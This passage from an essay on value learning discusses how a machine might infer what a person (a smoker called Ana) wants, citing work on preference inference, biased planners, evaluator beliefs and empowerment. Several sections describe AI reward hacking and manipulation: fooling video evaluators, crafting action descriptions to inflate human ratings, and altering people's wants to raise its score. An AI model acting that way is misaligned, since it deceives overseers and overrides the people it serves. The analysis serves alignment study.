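One reader objected that this shows only that true values would be hard to infer, not that they don't exist. The objection seems logically right. Lewis would add that some of the choices are better than others, because the common-sense theory of persons rules many of them out. Steiner's conclusion is more convincing for cases like the compulsive thief, where even good interpreters have to compromise.

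But if there are no true values, it isn't obvious what would count as a failure of value learning. An engineer can't compare what the machine has learned with what people really want, and someone could defend a machine that gave Ana a lifetime's supply of cigarettes by saying that it had served one acceptable version of her.

Steiner replies that we can compare inferred values with one another. In easy cases this gives the usual verdicts. For example, any reasonable account of the programmers who trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners implies that they didn't want the boat to crash around in circles. For harder cases, he describes how a machine could go wrong, without referring to true values. It could interpret people in ways they object to, settle conflicts between interpretations in ways they don't like, or push the world into a state so strange that describing people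 as having preferences no longer works.

The first two depend on meta-preferences, which are preferences about how others should interpret us and deal with our conflicts. Ana might want a machine to treat her craving as an obstacle instead of as one of her wishes. If so, a machine would be wrong to keep her supplied with cigarettes, even if its account of her predicted her perfectly. Steiner thinks people need no deeper justification for wanting a machine to reason about them in a particular way.

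To prevent the third failure, Steiner would have the machine avoid situations where the acceptable accounts disagree wildly. A commenter pointed out that this won't always be possible, because changes such as new technology can make every option unfamiliar. Steiner doesn't claim to have a complete solution. His list of open problems includes how to find models of people as agents within a large model of the world, and how to turn people's meta-preferences into changes in how the machine learns.

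He also admits that his standard is self-referential, since the machine has to infer meta-preferences from the same physical system as everything else. He considers this acceptable, and it may be if the machine starts with a roughly sensible account of people and lets them correct the details. But a machine that started with the sign-flipped account would assume that Ana reliably says the opposite of what she means. If she asked to be treated as someone trying to quit, it would conclude that she was asking to be treated as someone who wants to smoke, and it would take her protests as further evidence that it was right.

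## Could the assumptions be learned from people themselves?

A machine that took Ana's protests as proof that she doesn't want to quit could still predict exactly what her friends say about her, including that she does. A mechanistic model that includes the people around her can generate such judgements on demand. An engineer who can't define "want" might therefore tell the machine to apply the word to Ana the way those people do.

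### Asking everyone what Ana wants

The machine would start by simulating someone asking Ana whether she wants to quit smoking and giving her two buttons to answer with. It would simulate how her cells respond, from the sound reaching her ears to her finger pressing a button, and record which button she pressed. The simulated Ana understands the question, so the machine doesn't need a concept of wanting. The engineer still has to choose the question and know which button means yes.

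The machine then asks Ana again at the shop door. It also asks similar questions of her best friend, her colleague and a stranger who has watched her for one evening. The answers in the table are guesses.

| Who answers | Does Ana want to quit? | Was buying the pack a lapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at breakfast | Yes | Yes |
| Ana at the shop door | Yes, but not tonight | No |
| Her best friend | Yes | Yes |
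| Her colleague | Yes | Yes |
| The stranger | Probably | Yes, since she binned it unopened |

Finally, the machine uses the answers to choose a decomposition. On the sensible one, the purchase was a lapse. On the greedy one, in which Ana loves buying and binning, it wasn't. Suppose each judge is right with probability $q$, independently of the others. Four judges favour the sensible decomposition and one opposes it, so their answers multiply its odds by

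$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{4-1}.$$

If $q$ is 0.8, this is 64. The judges aren't really independent, though. If the friend and the colleague are only repeating what Ana told them, their answers add nothing to hers, and the factor drops to 4.

If $q$ is 0.2, the same answers count 64 to 1 against the sensible decomposition. More answers can't show that $q$ is above one half, because people who are reliably wrong about wants could give exactly the same ones. This is the sign-flipped account again, applied to the judges. Someone still has to assume that people are more often right than wrong about one another, which is a normative assumption, though a much shorter one than a list of every human bias.

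An engineer could avoid $q$ by defining what Ana wants as whatever most people who know her would say she wants. That seems too strong, because the judges could then never all be mistaken. A whole village may be sure that a young man wants to take over his father's farm when he wants to leave. If the engineer treats the judgements only as evidence, the machine can look for signs that they are wrong, but it needs some other idea of what it means to be wrong about a want.

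### Two trips to a café

In simple cases, people seem to agree. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe a map with a vegetarian café and two identical doughnut shops. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes the second doughnut shop, and she stops to eat there. This is a poor plan whatever she likes best, because the other doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Beth has similar tastes, but she takes a longer route that avoids the second shop and reaches the café.

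The experimenters showed 120 people one of these trips, after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. Participants rated several explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. For Alice, they gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation, and for Beth to those in which she avoided it. The earlier trips had pointed them towards this reading, and choosing lunch is a very familiar decision, but the result is still a small demonstration that people can distinguish a stranger's lapse from a preference after seeing very little.

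Evans and colleagues assumed that people are experts at inferring preferences in everyday settings, so they used these judgements to check a program that does the same. The program considers many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how often they make random errors and how they discount the future. Some discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. A naive discounter, like Alice, doesn't foresee that a nearby doughnut will outweigh the café, while a sophisticated one, like Beth, does.

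In another test, someone ate at the doughnut shop on two trips out of three. The program gave a probability of only 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A program without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the other trip as an error. The first program's estimate for the café rose when the experimenters assumed from the start that large random errors were less likely, so the inferred preference depended partly on an assumption about errors.

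The paper also mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and warns that a model could predict this person well without identifying what they value. Ana's case shows what the discounting assumption contributes. The calculation here is an illustration and not from the paper. Suppose a pack gives her a pleasure $r$ when she buys it and a cost $c$ a day later. At the shop she buys, so $r > c/(1+k)$. Suppose also that the evening before, she would gladly let someone block her card for the next day. At that distance the cost must outweigh the pleasure, so $r/(1+k) < c/(1+2k)$. Together,

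$$\frac{1+2k}{1+k}\, r < c < (1+k)\, r.$$

If $k$ is 1, the cost lies between 1.5 and 2 times the pleasure. For any positive $k$, the cost is greater than the pleasure, so without discounting she would be better off not buying.

But her behaviour alone doesn't show that the undiscounted values are the ones that count. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which is about AI systems that act in a person's interests as a trustee would, warns that a discount factor fitted to someone's behaviour may be an artefact of the method rather than a value the person holds. It suggests that an adviser could help people by correcting such inconsistencies in their behaviour. Most of Ana's judges would agree, which would be the machine's reason for using the undiscounted values.

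### Learning the bias from examples

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which biases their program could consider. People have many others, and assuming the wrong one can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A machine that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could do it again.

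One study tested whether a program could learn the planner from data instead of assuming it. The data came from simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were twelve kinds of these people: perfectly rational, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident, plus a version of each with random errors added.

The random errors follow the usual model, noisy rationality (also called Boltzmann rationality), in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If one of two options is better by 1 unit, a person following this model picks it about 73% of the time.

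Because any reward function fits any behaviour, the planner cannot be learned from behaviour without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that each demonstrator plans the same way on all similar grids, and added one of two further assumptions. Either the program knows the true rewards on some of the grids and can learn the planner there, or the demonstrator is close to rational, so the program starts with a rational planner and adjusts it. In the table, "reward recovered" is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner collects using the inferred rewards. The last column gives the share of the rational demonstrator's moves that the program predicted correctly after the walls moved.

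| Where the planner comes from | Reward recovered, average of all twelve | Reward recovered, rational demonstrator | Moves predicted, rational demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learns from grids with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Starts rational, then adjusts planner and rewards together | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
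| Adjusts planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Uses an exact planning algorithm and assumes rationality | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The program that learned everything from scratch predicted the rational demonstrator best but recovered almost none of the reward, while the exact algorithm predicted worst and recovered nearly all of it. Several moves are often equally good, which makes high accuracy hard to reach and may explain part of this result. Even so, the experiment clearly shows that a program can predict behavior well without recovering the preferences behind it. The extra assumption accounted for the difference in recovery.

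Learning the planner did better on average than assuming a wrong one. When the demonstrator was rational, however, the neural networks used to learn a planner planned imprecisely, which hurt the results more than their flexibility helped. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines need to combine data with what people already know about human biases. They simulated all their demonstrators because they could not otherwise know the true rewards. They also admit that real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so Ana may show none when she plans her holidays.

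With real people, the known rewards could come from judgements like those of Ana's friends. The machine could collect cases where nearly everyone agrees what a person wants, learn from these how wants lead to actions, and apply the result to harder cases. *Supervised Reward Inference* similarly proposes training a program on behaviour paired with the correct rewards, whatever faults the demonstrators have. In either method, a planner learned from agreed cases reproduces the judges' mistakes about those cases.

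### How wrong can the planner be?

Even a learned planner will be slightly inaccurate. In the grid experiment, a fairly simple mistaken assumption was enough to ruin the result. When the demonstrator's only fault was random error, a program that assumed noisy rationality recovered 90.7% of the reward, and one that assumed perfect rationality recovered 8.5%. Skalse and Abate's theoretical results also suggest that a slightly wrong model can ruin the result.

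Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more mixed conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They showed that small biases in behaviour can be constructed that make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. But they found conditions they consider reasonable under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

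A small calculation, not taken from their paper, shows how both can happen. Suppose Ana is noisily rational and a pack is really worth −1 to her, compared with walking past. Write $\beta$ for how strongly value affects her choices, so that

$$\log \frac{P(\text{buys})}{P(\text{walks past})} = \beta \times \text{value}.$$

Suppose the sign on the shop makes her buy 2.5 percentage points more often than this formula implies, and the machine's model doesn't account for the sign.

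| | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| How often she would buy without the sign | 26.9% | 48.75% |
| How often she actually buys | 29.4% | 51.25% |
| Value the machine infers | −0.88 | +1 |

The machine is off by about an eighth when her choices depend strongly on value, but when they depend on it only weakly, the same small error reverses the sign and the machine starts fetching cigarettes. More observations wouldn't help, because they would only make the 51.25% figure more precise.

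The dangerous cases are therefore those where people's actions are weak evidence of how much is at stake for them. Choices about smoking, saving and seeing a doctor seem to be examples, since their consequences are large and come late. Ana is a more extreme case because she buys a pack nearly every time, so the machine would draw the wrong conclusion with high confidence.

### When the judges have the facts wrong

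Using human judgements instead of actions adds another source of error. Ana's colleague may think she has had a good week because he never saw her smoke behind the office. If the machine treats his approval as a judgement of what really happened, it will learn to help her hide her smoking.

In a 2017 simulation, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that a machine should model what the evaluators believed had happened and treat their approval as a response to that belief. If the machine knows they thought the hand had grasped the ball, it can infer that they like grasping.

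In their theory, the evaluator cares about certain features of events. Let $f_i$ be how far feature $i$ is really present, $b_i$ how far the evaluator believes it is present, and $R_i$ how much the evaluator likes it. Then

$$\text{true value} = \sum_i f_i R_i, \qquad \text{rating} = \sum_i b_i R_i.$$

Suppose the colleague rates Ana's days and cares only whether she is smoke-free and whether she is cheerful. He gives 5 to a day he believes was both, which shows only that the two rewards add up to 5. He gives 3 to a day he believes was smoke-free but gloomy, so being smoke-free is worth 3 to him and being cheerful is worth 2. The machine can now score a day he misjudged. If Ana was cheerful but had smoked in secret, he would give the day a 5, although by his own standards it was worth 2.

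The second rating was essential. If he had always believed that Ana was smoke-free exactly when she was cheerful, no number of ratings would have separated the two rewards. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across everything he might observe that they can be combined into every set of features that can really occur. He must sometimes notice each kind of problem, though he doesn't have to understand every case.

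They also show how a prior assumption can make up for missing evidence. In one example, a hand moves around a grid of four squares and can press a button in one of them. The evaluator sees the grid from below and can't tell the near row from the far one. If the machine assumes that only pressing matters, and that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is, the ratings determine the rewards. Without the second assumption, the machine couldn't rule out that the evaluator likes a press in one position and dislikes it equally in the mirror image. The two would cancel in every rating, so no rating could have supported the assumption about orientation, even though it is sensible.

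The paper is purely theoretical, but it suggests a practical approach using two large AI models, one that recognises what really happened and one that simulates what an evaluator would believe. The machine would learn which features people like by fitting the second model to their ratings, then apply the result to the first. The second model could be the first one prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier version that still has human blind spots. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A model can imitate a person's answers without representing the world as that person does.

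A superintelligent system that had scanned the colleague's brain would still have to find his beliefs among his neurons, although it wouldn't have to guess them from outside. In the poker example, mistaking what a player believed about confident opponents was enough to reverse her apparent motive. Lang and Forré's equations also permit a model of the evaluator with a single feature called "goodness". This model fits all possible ratings, but it is useless because anyone who could specify it would already know the answer.

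### When the judges disagree

Correcting the colleague's beliefs helps only if the judges would agree once they had the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann cite several studies that suggest the judges might still disagree.

In 1984, Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. The Americans tended to refer to a person's character and the Indians to the circumstances. Miller related the difference to the cultures' ideas of what a person is, not to what the participants knew or had experienced. Some judges might say Ana is weak-willed, and others that nobody should have to walk past such a sign. Both groups could still think she wants to quit, so Miller's finding is stronger evidence that people explain lapses differently than that they disagree about what someone wants. But the different explanations would affect what help they recommended.

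Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's experiments of 1974 concern the standard of rationality itself. They used a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais had devised, which has two parts:

- Would you rather have a million dollars for certain, or an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing?
- Would you rather have an 11% chance of a million, or a 10% chance of five million?

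Many people take the certain million in the first part and the chance of five million in the second. Write $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ for how much a person values nothing, one million and five million. In terms of expected utility, the first choice requires

$$0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0,$$

and the second requires exactly the reverse. No set of values produces both choices, so one reading is that these people have made a mistake. Another is that they reasonably dread ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million, and that the formula leaves this out. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers were rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument, and so contradicted their own earlier verdict.

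People are no more stable when they judge themselves. Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig reported in 1983 that the order of questions can affect the values people express. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) studied the bias blind spot, people's tendency to miss biases in themselves that they notice in others. This tendency makes it risky to rely only on Ana's opinion of her own purchases, but her friends have blind spots too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any decomposition of a person's behaviour carries information about whoever made it, including their culture, their personality and how they were asked.

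People who disagree about the Allais puzzle can still agree about other things. Hardly anyone in any culture would say that Ana's only wish is to own a lighthouse, or that she wants lung cancer. Human judgements probably rule out nearly all the decompositions that simplicity allowed. They are much less reliable for choosing among the few that reasonable people would defend, including several accounts of what Ana wants at the shop door.

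### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong's own plan for supplying the missing assumptions tries to use conflicting judgements instead of choosing between them. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inference and humans build in the assumptions, definitions and method of combining the results.

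The plan starts from what Armstrong calls partial preferences. When Ana imagines climbing the stairs without getting out of breath and likes the thought better than wheezing, she is comparing two imagined situations that differ in one respect. Armstrong treats that comparison, with its strength, as a partial preference. To use this definition, the machine has to find out what the elements of her mental models stand for, which is information that her policy doesn't contain. Armstrong suggests checking which things in the world those elements vary with, and warns that the machine will find spurious matches if it may pick arbitrarily complicated elements.

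Ana has only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment. To get more, the machine works out how she would respond to short hypothetical questions. The questions must be short because a long conversation can create preferences she didn't have before. The machine then groups similar partial preferences, extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. It gives less weight to comparisons about extreme or unfamiliar situations.

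Meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences. In an invented example, Ana's wish for a cigarette has a weight of 6, her wish for healthy lungs 3 and her wish to keep her word 2. Buying a pack then scores $6 - 3 - 2 = 1$, so the machine should buy one. If she also wishes that her cravings had less hold on her, and this halves the weight of the craving, the score becomes $3 - 3 - 2 = -2$, and the machine should suggest a different street instead. If the meta-preference reduces the craving by only a tenth, the score is $5.4 - 3 - 2 = 0.4$, and the machine should still buy the pack. Armstrong doesn't let meta-preferences automatically overrule the preferences below them, so the result for Ana depends on how much the method lets them change the weights. He hopes that such details won't matter much as long as every version avoids disaster. They may not matter for avoiding disaster,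 but in this example the choice between two defensible settings determines whether the machine helps Ana smoke.

The method would also remove preferences that rest on factual errors, which may help with the person with anorexia. If her plan to eat almost nothing depends on a false belief about her body, the synthesis should discount it. But if she knows the facts and still wants to starve, her meta-preferences would support the plan. Armstrong accepts such results in moral cases, where an honest synthesis of a bigot's preferences will be bigoted.

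Armstrong acknowledges that he is choosing to define these features of mental models as a person's preferences, and that nothing in nature makes them so. He also chooses to use short questions rather than long reflection, to give less weight to strange situations, and to produce a utility function, because it is likely to stay the same when an AI modifies itself. On this view, the machine constructs Ana's utility function rather than discovering it. Armstrong gave the approach at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other methods.

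*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and underdefined preferences, and notes that there may be a cleaner way to combine them. A reader of the agenda said he values positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. He doubted that machine learning could extend his preference to such cases. Armstrong agreed that it can't yet, and assigned the problem to the step that works out what mental symbols stand for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to a premise of the whole approach, arguing that alignment work shouldn't treat preferences as basic.

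### Whose judgements count?

Both the survey of Ana's friends and Armstrong's synthesis still require someone to decide whom to ask and when. Ana answers differently at breakfast than at the shop door. Her mother, her doctor and the tobacco company's marketers all have views about what she wants, and some of them know her habits very well.

Other people's answers may also express their own wishes. For example, the colleague who says Ana wants to quit smoking would like her to quit. The same difficulty arises in a short post on *combining individual preference utility functions*, which considers adding up everyone's utilities weighted by intensity. One argument against this is that many people have preferences about how others should behave or what they should experience. If a simple sum included those preferences, whether Ana smokes could depend on how strongly her neighbours felt about it.

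Asking Ana whose opinion of her wishes she trusts would not settle this question, because her answer could depend on when she is asked. At breakfast she would probably say her own, as she is then, or her best friend's. At the shop door she might say that nobody else should interfere, including the person she was that morning. Each version of her endorses itself, and asking which version should choose the judge raises the same question again. A larger survey would not avoid the problem, because someone would still have to decide whom to include.

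The regress stops when a designer picks a rule. One possible rule is to go by what Ana would say, on a calm morning and with the relevant facts, that she wants a helper to do at the shop. This rule fits in a sentence, whereas a full theory of human bias might take many books. People who know nothing about planners or reward functions can also argue about it, and Ana herself could object if she is never calm in the morning. Companies would have a commercial interest in which rule is chosen. A tobacco company, for example, would have the machine ask Ana at the shelf, where she may be more tempted to buy cigarettes.

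## Must the system recover human agency, or could it ignore it?

A machine that follows what Ana would say on a calm morning still treats her as someone whose wishes matter. So did the other ways of finding out what she wants, and all of them needed assumptions that neither her behaviour nor her brain could supply. A machine that could do its job without looking for her wishes would avoid much of this difficulty.

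Whether the system could ignore human agency depends on its job. To predict Ana, a machine with enough computing power needs no notion of agency. Dennett thought his Martians would miss something real, but their predictions would be just as accurate. To benefit her, a machine has to make her life go better. To respect her, it has to leave some decisions to her even when it could make better ones. It is possible to benefit someone without respecting them. A vet who sets a cat's broken leg benefits the cat without asking what it wants. Doctors who give an adult a transfusion she has refused may save her life, but they haven't respected her.

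### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Some people expect intelligence alone to solve this problem. They argue that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand its makers, so they could simply tell it to do what people want. On this view, a machine that thought "make people happy" meant putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused about the world to become powerful.

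But a machine can understand an instruction perfectly and have no reason to follow it. Suppose its objective is to maximise the shop's cigarette sales. It may know that its plans would horrify Ana, but this will change the plans only if her horror affects sales. Learning more about her won't change the objective, because the objective determines what the machine does with anything it learns. It might still study her wishes to increase sales, as a tobacco company does, but it wouldn't need to if it could predict her behaviour from her neurons.

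The designers could instruct the machine to pursue what people want once it is clever enough to understand what that is. This instruction has to work in the first, less clever version, so they have to include a criterion for what counts as what people want. If the criterion is slightly off, the later version will pursue the wrong thing even though it knows exactly what its makers meant. They can't get the right criterion from the later version, because they need the criterion to build it.

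This argument predates modern language models, which weaken one part of it. These models learn what most requests mean before anyone trains them to carry requests out, so designers may be able to point to a concept of wanting that the system already has. Designers still have to make the system act on that concept. A system that learned about people from physics might have no such concept.

### Going by predicted approval

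Christiano has proposed a design that needs no reward function for Ana. The machine predicts how highly a chosen person would rate each available action after considering it at length, and it takes the action with the highest predicted rating. A mechanistic model is enough for this, because the machine can simulate Ana reading a description of the action and record which number her finger presses. If "suggest a different street" gets 8 out of 10 and "fetch a pack" gets 3, it suggests the street without having to determine whether her purchases are lapses.

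But the machine has to describe the action to her, and her rating may depend on the wording. Suppose she rates the street 8 however the machine describes it, while her ratings of the pack vary with the description, averaging 3 with a standard deviation of 2. If the machine can try a thousand descriptions and the ratings follow a bell curve, the highest rating for the pack will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, or 9.5. That is higher than the street's 8, so the machine will fetch the pack, having found a description that influences her much as the sign outside the shop does.

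A designer can reduce the problem by fixing the format of the descriptions in advance, which may be enough for simple errands. For complicated plans, somebody has to choose what to mention. The designer then needs to distinguish a description that informs Ana from one that pushes her towards a number, even though both appear in a model of her neurons as patterns of light followed by a key press.

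### Deferring to a simulated person

Christiano's earlier proposal, indirect normativity, goes further by defining the machine's objective as the output of a process that nobody ever has to run. The designers use recordings of a person's brain to pick out a mathematical model of it. They then specify an imaginary setting in which this person has an unlimited computer and as much time as she likes. She can think, run experiments and simulate other people to talk to. The real machine maximises the utility function she would write down at the end.

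The machine can reason about this process without completing it, as a mathematician can prove things about a calculation too long for any computer to finish. It could probably work out quite early that she wouldn't write "cover the Earth in cigarettes".

The definition mentions a brain, a computer and an output, but not wants. A machine built on it is therefore the best example of one that could serve people without a concept of agency, since the simulated person has the concept and does the interpreting.

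However, the process returns whatever she writes. Someone who spends a thousand subjective years in a virtual room may reach wise conclusions, or she may go mad. Her friends would distinguish a considered judgement from a breakdown by the same sort of standard that makes Ana's purchase a lapse. The definition contains no such standard, so the designers have to choose a setting in which they trust her to stay sane.

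Even if the design works, it ensures that people benefit, not that their choices are respected. If a simulated Ana concluded after centuries of thought that the real Ana should move to the countryside, the machine would have a reason to move her there over her protests. It would stop only if the utility function gave weight to those protests.

### Promoting welfare

A designer could also ignore people's opinions and promote something measurable, such as years of healthy life or activity in the brain circuits behind "liking". The machine would then do whatever its model predicts will raise that quantity most. This suits a mechanistic model, since heart attacks and tar deposits are physical. Hedonism also gives the approach a respectable philosophical basis. On this view, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, whether or not the person wanted those pleasures.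 For example, a newborn in pain is better off without it, and we can know this without working out her preferences.

In Ana's case, a machine that maximises years of healthy life would reach the answer most of her friends would give, without deciding between rival accounts of what she wants. But the same machine would take cigarettes away from a woman of ninety who has smoked happily all her life and has thought about the risks, and it would stop people from climbing mountains.

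The designer could add pleasure to the measure, but would then have to decide how many months of life a year of pleasant smoking is worth. The obvious way to decide this for a particular person is to find out how much each matters to her, which again requires value learning. If the designer instead applied the same tradeoff to everyone, the machine would need no concept of agency, but it would run many people's lives according to a tradeoff they reject.

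Pleasure is also hard to measure from the outside. The experimenters who gave sugar to mutant mice used licking movements as a sign of enjoyment. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer considers an AI that understands physics and neuroscience far better than people do but has no access to what it is like to be human. It resembles a colour scientist who has lived only in a black-and-white room and doesn't know what it is like to see red. Such a machine could track every signal in Ana's brain and still need people to tell it which signals were worth having more of.

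### Keeping people's options open

The designs that come closest to helping without any theory of what people want try to give them more control over what happens. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment. For a person in state $s$, this is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p}\; I(A; S_T \mid s),$$

where $A$ is a sequence of her actions and $S_T$ is the state $T$ steps later. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the actions reveal about the outcome, and the maximum covers every possible way $p$ of choosing actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can reach. Someone who can get to four rooms has 2 bits of it, and opening up four more rooms gives her 3.

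In one illustration, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer her goal guesses wrongly and opens B. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase her empowerment, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

Du and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where a simulated person heads straight for a goal but can't move the heavy blocks in her way. A robot can move them, and it can see the person and the blocks but not the goal. The table shows how often she reached the goal within 1,000 steps, over 100 trials with random goals. The average number of steps in successful trials is in brackets.

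| What the robot does | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

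Goal inference fails when the robot puts a block on top of the goal. The person then waits beside the block, which gives the robot no further information, and neither of them moves again. A robot that maximises empowerment would clear the square, but it is slower because it also opens paths that the person doesn't need.

Du and colleagues then tried the method with real people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game where the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. Computing empowerment would have taken too long, so they used the spread of the craft's possible final positions instead. The assistant learned to stabilise the craft, and players landed it more often.

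This is good evidence that a machine can help someone without knowing her goal, but weaker evidence that it can do without the idea of an agent, because the method requires knowing which events are the person's actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) states this as its one structural assumption. The paper replaces the maximum over all ways of acting with the way the person actually acts, which makes the measure practical in more complicated settings such as *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game.

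For a system with a mechanistic model, that replacement has an odd consequence, which the paper doesn't discuss. An action can't reveal more about the future than there was uncertainty about the action itself, so

$$I(a; s^+ \mid s) \leq H(a \mid s),$$

where $s^+$ is a future state and $H$ is the uncertainty about the action $a$ given the present state. If the state says only where Ana is standing, her next move is uncertain and the measure works. If it includes her neurons, and they determine what she does next, the uncertainty is zero. Her measured empowerment is then also zero, whatever the machine does for her.

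The original measure avoids this result because it covers everything Ana could do, including what she never would, but someone then has to specify what she could do. Her fingers could physically enter the combination of any safe in the city. If every sequence of key presses counts, the contents of all those safes are within her power, even though she knows none of the combinations. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from a given model of human behaviour, which can include what people know about the machine's actions and what they expect of one another. Such a model could exclude the safes, but it would rely on knowledge and expectations, which the intentional stance attributes to people.

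People also don't always want more options. Suppose Ana asks the machine to block her card near the shop. With the card she can either buy or walk past, which gives her 1 bit of empowerment over the next five minutes. Without it she has 0 bits, so a machine that looks five minutes ahead will refuse. One that looks thirty years ahead might agree, because death or serious illness would take away many of her options. The designer has to choose $T$, and that choice determines whether the machine helps Ana quit.

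The paper on inferring no rewards proves that increasing a person's control guarantees her a minimum average reward if she is noisily rational, her possible goals are spread evenly over all states, and the machine looks far enough ahead. The guarantee therefore assumes a fairly simple kind of agent, and Ana isn't one. Someone also has to decide whose control the machine should increase. A robot that clears Ana's path by pushing a block into her colleague's makes him worse off, which is the conflict named in the title of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025). *A Fair Objective* combines everyone's power into one objective, which requires judging how to weigh one person's options against another's.

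### When the machine can change what people want

All these designs have trouble when the machine can influence the person it serves. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse this in an appendix, where they mention a machine that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they really like it.

Their model adds a switch to the person's world. When the switch is off, she behaves as usual, and when it is on, she maximizes some other reward function that the machine has chosen. The switch could represent propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. Her complete policy covers both settings, so it includes what she does when someone is coercing her.

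Suppose an unusually rational version of Ana avoids cigarettes when the switch is off, and that turning it on gives her a drug that makes her smoke all day. Three accounts predict her behaviour perfectly:

- She is rational in both settings, and the drug changed what she wants.
- The drug took control of her, but by coincidence it makes her do exactly what she now wants.
- She wants the same thing as before, and the drug makes her act against it.

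The third account is the only one on which she does badly by her own standards after taking the drug. Armstrong and Mindermann use this to define overriding. A machine overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret according to that function. The drug can count as overriding only if her reward function stays the same when someone turns the switch on. If the function changes along with her behaviour, there is no regret, and the drug appears to serve her.

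A machine that maximises Ana's approval, pleasure or life satisfaction could raise its score by changing her, and a model of her neurons would represent the change as one more series of causes. To count the change as a wrong done to her, the machine needs a representation of what she wanted that stays the same when her behaviour changes. This is the best reason to think that it must recover something like her wishes.

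Having that idea isn't enough to protect her, however. Suppose the machine is 98% sure that she wants what she wanted before, and gives a 2% chance to the account on which she wants whatever it has made her pursue. Write $\epsilon$ for that small chance, $R$ for her original reward function, $R^a$ for the new one and $\pi^a$ for the behaviour that is best for it. The expected reward from overriding her is

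$$\epsilon\, V^*_{R^a} + (1-\epsilon)\, V^{\pi^a}_{R},$$

where the first $V$ is the most that anyone can get according to $R^a$, and the second is what the new behaviour earns according to $R$.

This example uses invented numbers and the same rewards as before: −1 for buying a pack, +1 for binning it and +1 for walking past the shop. Over ten evenings, the ordinary, imperfect Ana, left alone, buys and bins a pack every evening and scores 0. If she always walked past the shop, she would score 10. The machine could also make her want only to sit on her sofa and count her breaths. She would then score 0 by her old wishes, because she would never walk past the shop or bin a pack. By her new wish, she would earn 1 for every breath and could score 1,000 in a thousand moments.

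| What the machine does | Total if her wishes stay the same (98%) | Total if she wants what she now pursues (2%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes her a perfectly rational quitter | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Makes her want only to count breaths | 0 | 1,000 | 20 |

The machine chooses the sofa even though it assigns almost no chance to this helping her, because an improbable wish can still determine the choice if it is easy to satisfy. If the probability of the second account were below 1%, the machine would instead turn her into a rational quitter, still without asking her. Leaving her alone is the worst option in both cases, because any machine that maximises an imperfect person's reward can increase that reward by taking over the person's decisions.

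Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their definition gives no grounds for objecting to this. It has no neutral baseline, so failing to make Ana perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. They say their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination", which means it represents a person's preferences but not her right to pursue them badly.

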